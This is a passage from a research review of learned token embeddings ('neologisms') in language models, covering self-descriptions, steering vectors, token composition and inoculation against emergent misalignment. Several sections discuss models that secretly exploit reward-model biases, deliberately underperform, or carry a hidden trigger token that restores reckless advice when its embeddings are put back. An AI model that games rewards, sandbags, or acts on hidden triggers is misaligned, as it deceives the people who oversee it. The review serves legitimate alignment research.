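The wrong-answer word is the clearest case. The training answers came from an instruction to be factually wrong, fatally flawed or otherwise incorrect, and they scored 7.6 out of 10 for wrongness. The description that Gemini compiled was instead an instruction to give a randomly selected word or a random string of characters, with misspellings and grammatical errors. Answers to that instruction scored 9.3, which is why the description closed 127% of the gap. Gibberish is a wrong answer, but someone who read only the description would get a false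 idea of the training data. This word also has a problem of its own, because the questionnaire asks what the word means and then requests a wrong answer, so a model that gave a false definition would be following the instruction.

A stricter test would check whether readers could tell answers written with the description from answers written with the learned word. If they couldn't, the description would have captured much more than a single score can measure.

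It is also unclear how much of the description comes from Gemma. The summary for the "like" word specifies a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone", which sounds like a description of the starting word "single", and then frequent fillers such as "like" and "you know?". Gemma's replies are full of "like", but none describes the habit. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected it in the wording of the replies.

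The same may have happened with flattery, where the description closed 100% of the gap. When the questionnaire asked what flattering responses are like, Gemma called them formal and almost robotic in one reply, and clever and playful in the other two. Meanwhile, it praised the user's question as fantastic and insightful. Gemini's summary begins with an instruction to give the user a warm compliment. Gemma wasn't completely wrong about the word, since its replies about the word's sentiment mentioned warmth and admiration. But a capable reader could have written much the same instruction just by watching Gemma flatter people.

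Researchers could easily check this by giving Gemini a dozen ordinary answers written with the learned word, none of them about the word's meaning, and asking it to write an instruction that would produce them. If that instruction worked as well as the summary of the questionnaire, asking Gemma to explain itself would have added nothing. Hewitt and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Gemini also had to choose between conflicting replies. To cause wrong answers, Gemma proposed picking a random word from a list that included "banana" and "bicycle", explaining how to build a self-aware AI from household materials, and playing a philosophical chatbot named Zenith. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that some questions don't work for some words, and they intend the score to measure the total useful information in the replies. That is reasonable, but it means the 83% average reflects Gemma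 and Gemini together.

Some of the raw replies are correct. Gemma described single-sentence responses as complete, self-contained sentences "expressed in exactly one sentence". Mistral described "~short" responses as quick and concise, and "~kidmode" responses as simple, clear and easy for kids to understand. The models had never seen definitions of these words, so these replies are evidence that a model can put the meaning of a trained embedding into English. But they can't do this reliably. When Park and colleagues asked for an instruction that would cause "~short" answers, Mistral recommended taking a deep breath and repeating positive affirmations.

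Mistral also occasionally made up words. While describing "~kidmode" answers, it produced "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", and it explained the second as making things simple and easy to understand for everyone. Park and colleagues think these were probably garbled versions of "~kidmode", since they hadn't trained the model to write the learned word but, unlike Hewitt's group, hadn't blocked it from doing so either. They also consider whether Mistral coined "Poornessily" from meaningful parts, with "poor" in the sense of unadorned.

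### Models that describe their own training

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues found similar self-descriptions in models whose weights they fine-tuned. They trained the models on examples of behaviour such as risky betting, without describing it, and the models then reported that they were inclined to take risks. Most of these reports took a structured form, such as the probability the model gave to the word "risky" in a sentence about itself. Hewitt and colleagues' models wrote free text, which is a harder test.

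This ability may not require anything like introspection. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) argues that steering vectors can explain it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour towards a trait. If fine-tuning on risky bets amounts to adding a "risk" direction everywhere, the model will choose riskier bets and also describe itself in riskier words. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) supports this by producing the self-reports with a LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible. A learned word is also a single vector, so the explanation extends easily to it. It would also explain the flattery and "like" transcripts, in which the behaviour shows up in the description.

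Evidence is mixed on whether such reports can be trusted. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that makes a model broadly harmful, then on data that reverses the change. The models rated themselves significantly more harmful after the first fine-tuning than before it or after the second. So self-reports can track a large change in one model, although a model with a general tendency to say harmful things might also say them about itself.

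*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) set a more demanding test. It asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and compared their predictions with their measured behaviour across nine evaluations. The correlation was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. The same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their behaviour slightly better (0.28), and other models' predictions about themselves matched it better still (0.35). Frontier models showed no detectable advantage in self-knowledge. The models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

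A learned word is an easier case, because the question contains the word and so points the model to what it should describe. But Blandfort and Pawar's method still applies. A self-description is informative about the model's own knowledge only if it is better than what an outsider could say, and the missing Gemini comparison would test this.

Other researchers train models to give better reports. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) introduced an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its fine-tuning changed it. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach by training one LoRA across hundreds of models with known, implanted behaviours. When tested on behaviours left out of the adapter's training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the adapter described them correctly 77.3% of the time. Without the adapter,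 Qwen3 models of every size did so less than 10% of the time.

However, the adapter's reports have gaps and false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to a model that secretly exploited the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The reports covered 16 of the model's 52 implanted behaviours but never their common goal. In another test, the adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from models that underperformed on purpose and in 15.8% of responses from models that didn't.

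### A word for a steering vector

Learned words can also help interpret other tools, such as steering vectors. One experiment used them to study what a steering vector means to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experimenters followed the recipe behind Anthropic's *persona vectors*, which are steering vectors for personality traits. They prompted the model for evil and normal answers to the same questions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. When they added the resulting "evil" vector, a language model judge gave the steered answers an average of 92.89 out of 100 for evil.

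The experimenters then trained one word on the original evil answers and another on the answers produced by steering. The model's description of the first word fit the evil answers. Its description of the second, again condensed by a language model, was of a kind of masochistic existential dread with only a hint of evil.

They checked this description against the vector itself. They prompted the model for answers that were "dreadful but not evil", without using the vector or a learned word, and measured how far the activations for that text pointed along the "evil" vector. The match was about as strong as for the steered answers, yet the judge gave the text only 18.71 for evil. This is a better test than a plug-in score because it separates the description from the trait the vector was supposed to represent.

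The vector seems to contain both dread and evil, so the experimenters go a little too far when they conclude that it is better described as a dread vector that induces evil. Text written to be "evil but not dreadful" matched the vector almost as well, and answers written with the dread word still scored 80.21 for evil.

The results for two other traits were weaker. The model described its word for sycophancy mainly as warmth, with synonyms such as "smitten" and "head-over-heels". Answers that were "warm but not sycophantic" matched the vector, but their sycophancy score fell only from 89.13 to 55.37. The model described its word for hallucination as mysticism, and mystical answers matched the vector without a large drop in the hallucination score. These answers tended to correct a false premise and then play along with it, such as by imagining President Kennedy's meeting with aliens. It is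 debatable whether the judge should have counted that as hallucination.

One critic blamed the training text. Its "evil" answers read like a drama student playing a villain, but evil people mostly talk like everyone else, so "evil" may have been the wrong label. Similarly, sycophancy in chatbots may be closer to warmth and eagerness to please than to scheming. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the word trained on the original answers was described as evil and only the word trained on steered answers was described as dread.

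Another critic thought the results showed more about how much unintended meaning steering vectors carry, and how hard it is to train a word that a model will describe faithfully, than about the model's real conception of its character. This critic also distrusted the similarity measure, which reduces activations with thousands of dimensions to one number, *a*·*v*/|*v*|, where *a* is the activation and *v* the steering vector. Two texts can get the same number even if their activations differ in every other direction, and the number grows with the size of *a*, whatever the text means.

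## Do learned words combine like ordinary words, and can they contain unwanted behaviour?

Most experiments with learned words use one word at a time, but people can negate ordinary words, join them with "and" and put them into new sentences. If a learned word behaves like an ordinary word, people should be able to do the same with it.

### Three words trained together

Hewitt and colleagues tried the hardest version of this in Gemma-3-4B-IT. They trained one word for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one, "likely", for answers more probable under a stronger Gemini model. "Likely" is the most interesting because nobody has a ready English description of what makes an answer probable under Gemini.

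Gemini first answered each question, then edited its answer to be shorter or to contain more numbers. For "likely", the researchers sampled many answers from Gemini and looked for ones whose average log-probability per byte was at least 0.03 higher than the original answer's. They then checked each new answer against the other criteria. A short answer that was also likely became an example of "a short, likely answer", so the model was trained on the words together as well as separately.

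The three concepts conflict. Shorter answers usually contain fewer numbers, and requiring a short or numerical answer makes it harder to raise the answer's probability under Gemini. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the requested concepts. For all three, it is H = 3 / (1/s + 1/n + 1/l), where s, n and l are the shares of answers that are short, numerical and likely.

| Requested | Five examples in the prompt | Learned words |
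|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

On the simpler goals, five examples in the prompt worked as well as the learned words or better. The learned words did better only when the request included "likely", and they tied with the examples on "short and likely". On the request combining all three goals, the learned words raised the share of likely answers from 24% to 67% but cut the share of numerical ones from 87% to 47%. A score of 0.48 averages three separate success rates, so it doesn't mean that 48% of answers met all three criteria.

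The model may have only partly learned "likely" as a separate concept. Asking for a short answer made 72% of answers likely, compared with 67% when using the "likely" word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the model learned part of the word's meaning from answers that were both short and likely. But they note that the word doesn't just mean "short", because when they asked for answers that were both numerical and likely, only 4% were short. However, only 24% of those answers were likely, compared with 10% when they asked only for numerical answers. The word therefore adds something beyond brevity, though less than the 67% suggests.

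### Negation and unfamiliar sentences

Hewitt and colleagues also tested five of their simple words in sentences other than "Give me a [new word] answer". They compared words trained on that one sentence with words trained on ten positive wordings and six negative ones. For the negative wordings, such as "Give me a not [new word] answer", they swapped the chosen and rejected responses. A third version of the training added a penalty of 0.1 · max(‖e‖ − 1, 0) to discourage the embedding *e* from growing unusually long.

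| Test | One training sentence | Many sentences | Many sentences and length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| One word, several wordings | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| One word, negated | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Two words | 52% | 76% | 54% |
| Two words, one negated | 80% | 76% | 89% |

Each figure is the share of the gap closed, except in the negation tests, where it is 100% minus that share. A model that ignored the new word would therefore score 100% on negation. The 76% in the first column means that a word trained on one sentence still moved answers about a quarter of the way towards the behaviour the user had asked to avoid.

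A word trained on a single sentence is closely tied to that sentence, and two such words used together close only about half the gap. Training on varied sentences helps a lot, but those words were also trained for about ten times as many steps, which may explain some of the gain. The length penalty improved every other score but lowered the two-word score back to 54%, and it isn't clear why.

Park and colleagues trained "~short" and "~kidmode" separately and had a similar problem when they used both at once. The share of the gap that "~kidmode" closed fell from 69.2% to 23.4%, while the share for "~short" fell only from 95.5% to 84.5%. So "~short" seems to have mostly overridden "~kidmode", even though the two requests hardly conflict, since a short explanation for a child is a normal thing to ask for. The answers also scored lowest for accuracy and relevance of all the methods they tried.

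Modifiers worked better, at least in the example Park and colleagues give. Asked to explain natural language processing, Mistral gave a simple answer for "~kidmode", a more technical one for "not ~kidmode" and a still more technical one for "anti-~kidmode". They take this as evidence that the word marks a position on a scale and isn't just on or off. However, their rejected training answers were deliberately full of jargon, so the training data already included the technical end of the scale.

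Learned words might combine better if the word joining them were also learned. Radevski and colleagues trained separate tokens for 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as the language, length or capitalisation of an answer. They then froze those tokens and trained one more to join them, using pairs of behaviours. An extra penalty kept the joining token from resembling any behaviour token. They tested it on Qwen3-8B with three behaviours at once, including behaviours that were not used to train the joining token.

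Separately trained tokens can be combined fairly well, but the model had to learn how to combine them. Putting the three tokens side by side satisfied all three requests 33.2% of the time. Placing the model's ordinary "and" between them raised this to 47.1%, and the trained joining token raised it to 59.5%. Plain English instructions scored 54.0%, and tokens and instructions together scored 62.9%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed no such advantage over English, scoring 39.5% with tokens and 40.2% with instructions. The order of the tokens also mattered more than the order of the English instructions.

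### Words for skills

Berthon and colleagues, whose skill neologisms appeared at ICML in 2026, vary the training data instead. Every training sample requires the target skill, usually alongside other skills the model already has. The new word is meant to capture only the skill that the samples share, while the model supplies the others. Each "word" is a string of 20 trained embeddings, so it has more capacity than the single embeddings in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments.

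The existing word "XOR" is a natural precedent for learned words. Four open models did better at this logical operation when the prompt named it than when it described it. Naming the related operation XNOR didn't help. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, so the models had probably seen it in enough contexts to associate it with a procedure.

For a controlled test, Berthon and colleagues taught a small Qwen model seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each. They then froze the model and trained words for two new operations. SHIFT moves the digits one place to the right, turning 472 into 247, and INV-POL replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1, turning 472 into 101. Each training run left out one old operation, so they could test the new word combined with an operation it had never been trained with.

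Accuracy on these unfamiliar pairs averaged 85% for the INV-POL word and 72% for the SHIFT word. When the training samples contained only the new operation by itself, accuracy was 36% and 46%. This is good evidence that a word becomes easier to combine when its training data already contains combinations. Accuracy varied widely between pairs, though. For SHIFT, it was 92% with adding but only 46% with sorting in descending order. Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs also fell once a word had more than 20 embeddings, so more capacity didn't help.

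Berthon and colleagues then put the SHIFT and INV-POL words, which they had trained separately, in one prompt. The combination beat prompts containing up to 100 examples of each skill, at every digit-string length they tried. But this pair is an easy case, because the two operations give the same result in either order. Shifting 472 and then applying INV-POL gives 110, and so does applying INV-POL first. The test therefore can't show whether the model applies two new skills in the right sequence.

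They repeated the idea in ordinary language with Skill-Mix, a benchmark in which a model writes a short text illustrating several named skills. They chose two forms of argument that Llama 3.2 3B handled badly. Modus ponens has the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", and a statistical syllogism applies a generalisation that is mostly true to a particular case. GPT-5 wrote 300 training texts for each, none of which combined the two.

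On 50 requests that called for both skills, a model given only one of the trained words did well on that skill and poorly on the other. Given both words, it did well on both skills. The prompts also contained an English definition and an example of each skill, so the words only supplemented an explanation. The result is still better than what Park and colleagues got with two words, most likely because of the mixed training data.

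### A name or only a command?

Someone who understands the word "flattery" can flatter on request, but they can also recognise flattery in a letter, say which of two letters contains more of it, and name it when they see it. Hewitt and colleagues trained their words almost entirely through requests for a certain kind of answer, which might teach a model only to follow the word as an instruction.

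In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tested this in a pilot with two small Qwen models. In one test, the model had to identify whether a text showed the concept. To pass, its answers had to rank a text with the concept above one without it at least 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the other test, the model had to choose which of two texts showed more of the concept. To pass, it had to choose the same text regardless of the order in which the two were presented, for at least 60% of the pairs.

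Words trained with the prompt "Give me a [new word] answer" failed in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and training loss. Words trained on questions about the concept passed for every model and concept, though one of 18 repeat runs narrowly failed. These questions asked the model to name the behaviour in a text, say whether a text contained it, compare two texts, or choose the change that would remove it.

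The comparison favours the second group, since those words were trained on the kind of question used in the test, though with different texts. But it shows that a word can control a model's answers even when the model can't recognise what the word refers to. The pilot didn't test whether words trained on questions control answers equally well.

For their main experiments, Africa and Holmes trained words on larger versions of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, using all these questions, a request for a one-sentence description, and the usual "Give me a" request. They also let the models write the new word, which Hewitt and colleagues had blocked. Recognition and comparison were nearly perfect for every word except those for harassment. Naming was harder. The words for reckless sports and financial advice scored at least 69% in Qwen and OLMo, but only 44% to 65% in Gemma.

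Africa and Holmes then asked each model 90 times, in three wordings, what its word for reckless sports advice meant. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", followed by a few answers such as "risky", "careless" and "negligence". Gemma's answers were mostly "understand", "lied" and "succeed". OLMo's were "entity", "object" and "thing", probably because the word's embedding started as a copy of "thing" and stayed close to it. So a model can recognise reckless advice as an instance of the word almost perfectly and still be unable to define it. Obeying, recognising, naming and defining a word are far less closely linked in these models than in people.

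### Hiding bad behaviour behind a word

Africa and Holmes wanted to use these words to contain unwanted behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Developers may still want the data because it also teaches something useful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues proposed adding to the training examples a short instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. The model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction and shows much less of it without the instruction. Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6.

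Because the instruction is in English, a user can type it and bring the behaviour back. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Don't Inoculate Everything* by mixing in clean examples. They also tried adding a password that the developer can block. In a small pilot with a reserved token as the password, the unwanted trait scored 74.4 with the token and at most 17.3 without it.

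Africa and Holmes go further and replace the whole English instruction with a learned word. They first train the word on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad trait, keeping the model frozen. They then fine-tune the model with LoRA on 5,000 examples. Half of these are clean, and the rest show the bad trait and have the word as their entire system prompt. They delete the word's embeddings before releasing the model, so if a user types something that looks like the word, the model processes it as ordinary characters.

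Compared with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method, this cut Qwen's misaligned answers to general questions under the English label from 32% to 0.1% after training on extreme-sports advice. However, an untrained token achieved nearly the same reduction. The table shows averages for sports and financial advice across the three models. "Danger" is a judge's score from 0 to 1 for answers to questions on the training topic, with no label in the prompt.

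| Label used in fine-tuning | Misaligned answers when a user types the English label | Danger without a label |
|---|---|---|
| English | 17.9% | 0.126 |
| English, after extra training on the pairs | 25.7% | 0.123 |
| New token, copied from "thing" | 2.0% | 0.152 |
| New token, trained on the pairs | 1.8% | 0.129 |

Most of the protection against the English label therefore comes from not using English. Training the word also reduced the danger score without a label from 0.152 to 0.129, although the difference was larger than the variation between runs in only three of six cases. When the token was just a copy of "thing", typing "thing" brought the reckless advice back on Qwen and Gemma, but this didn't happen with the trained word.

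Africa and Holmes explain this through the models' activations. They compared the learned word's activations with those from about 1,040 typed prompts, and divided the distance to the nearest prompt by the typical distance between neighbouring prompts. This ratio was 7.9 for Qwen, 2.7 for Gemma and 22.4 for OLMo, while 95% of typed prompts scored below about 2. Most of the typed prompts were single random tokens, so the comparison is weaker evidence about prompts designed to get close to the learned word. On Gemma and OLMo, the separation appeared only after fine-tuning under the word, so the word's meaning alone didn't create it.

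The method can also remove useful behaviour. The training answers included historical background, which represented behaviour a developer would want to keep. Qwen and Gemma kept it about as often as with the English label, or more often. OLMo lost some of it, and after training on financial advice it gave historical background in 26.5% of answers, compared with 47.2% for the English label. In Qwen and OLMo, the learned word raised the probability of words that typically open a historical account. It had apparently come to represent part of the good behaviour as well as the bad, so deleting it removed some of both.

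The method failed on two other traits, sycophancy and harassment. After training on sycophantic answers, Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers 27.4% of the time without any label, compared with 29.8% without inoculation and 17.7% with the English method. The learned word was still clearly separated from the typed prompts, but hiding a word can't help if the model picks up the behaviour without it. For harassment, the English label was a direct request for a mean reply, which the original Qwen would already write, and hiding a token doesn't stop a model from following an ordinary instruction.

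Even where the method works, the trait is still in the model. When Africa and Holmes put the deleted embeddings back, the reckless advice returned. Stronger attacks also recovered part of it from Gemma and OLMo without the embeddings. Africa and Holmes argue that hiding a capability can be better than deleting it if a developer wants trusted users to keep access. They also compared the method with GRAFT, which collects the bad updates in separate parameters and then deletes those parameters. The trait usually appeared less often with GRAFT, but after sports training, Gemma kept the historical background in only 13% of answers with GRAFT, compared with 89% with the learned word.

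Typing a special token doesn't necessarily unlock the knowledge it controls. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) uses a marker token to control hazardous knowledge, and the developer leaves the token out when serving the model. The paper's Qwen2.5-14B model refused 86.3% of hazardous biology questions without the token and 88.8% when a user typed it.

### Teaching the whole model about a token

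O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to give a token its meaning much earlier. They trained all the parameters of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 million tokens of documents about a "quarantine" mode marked by a new token. In the documents, AI systems misbehave inside this mode and behave well outside it. Because the rest of the model changes too, this is not neologism learning in the strict sense. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

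Misalignment on questions unlike the training data fell from 0.41 to 0.17, and risky advice fell from 0.49 to 0.21. The model still picked up harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German. But ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice further, reduced misalignment on the other questions about as much, and preserved the harmless habits better. With reinforcement learning, the token gave more consistent protection when risky advice was the only task, but prompting did better when the model also learned to follow formatting instructions.

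The gain also depended on model size and the number of documents. The same recipe did little for a 30-billion-parameter model, and at 550 billion parameters it reduced misalignment on unfamiliar questions but not risky advice. Adding more documents eventually made the results worse. Documents in which the special mode made an AI talk about baking also reduced misalignment somewhat, so part of the effect does not come from teaching the model that the token permits bad behaviour.

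The most awkward result is that the token wasn't necessary. Telling the model in ordinary English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised risky advice from 0.21 to 0.51, slightly above the level without the special documents. Africa and Holmes suggest that this approach was weaker because it lacked fine-tuning under the word, but O'Brien and colleagues did fine-tune with the token in the prompt. The English around the token is a more likely cause. O'Brien and colleagues placed the token in sentences about being an AI assistant in a certain mode, whereas Africa and Holmes used their word alone. When Africa and Holmes instead added their word to an English label, the label still triggered the bad behaviour, making 28% of Gemma's answers misaligned.
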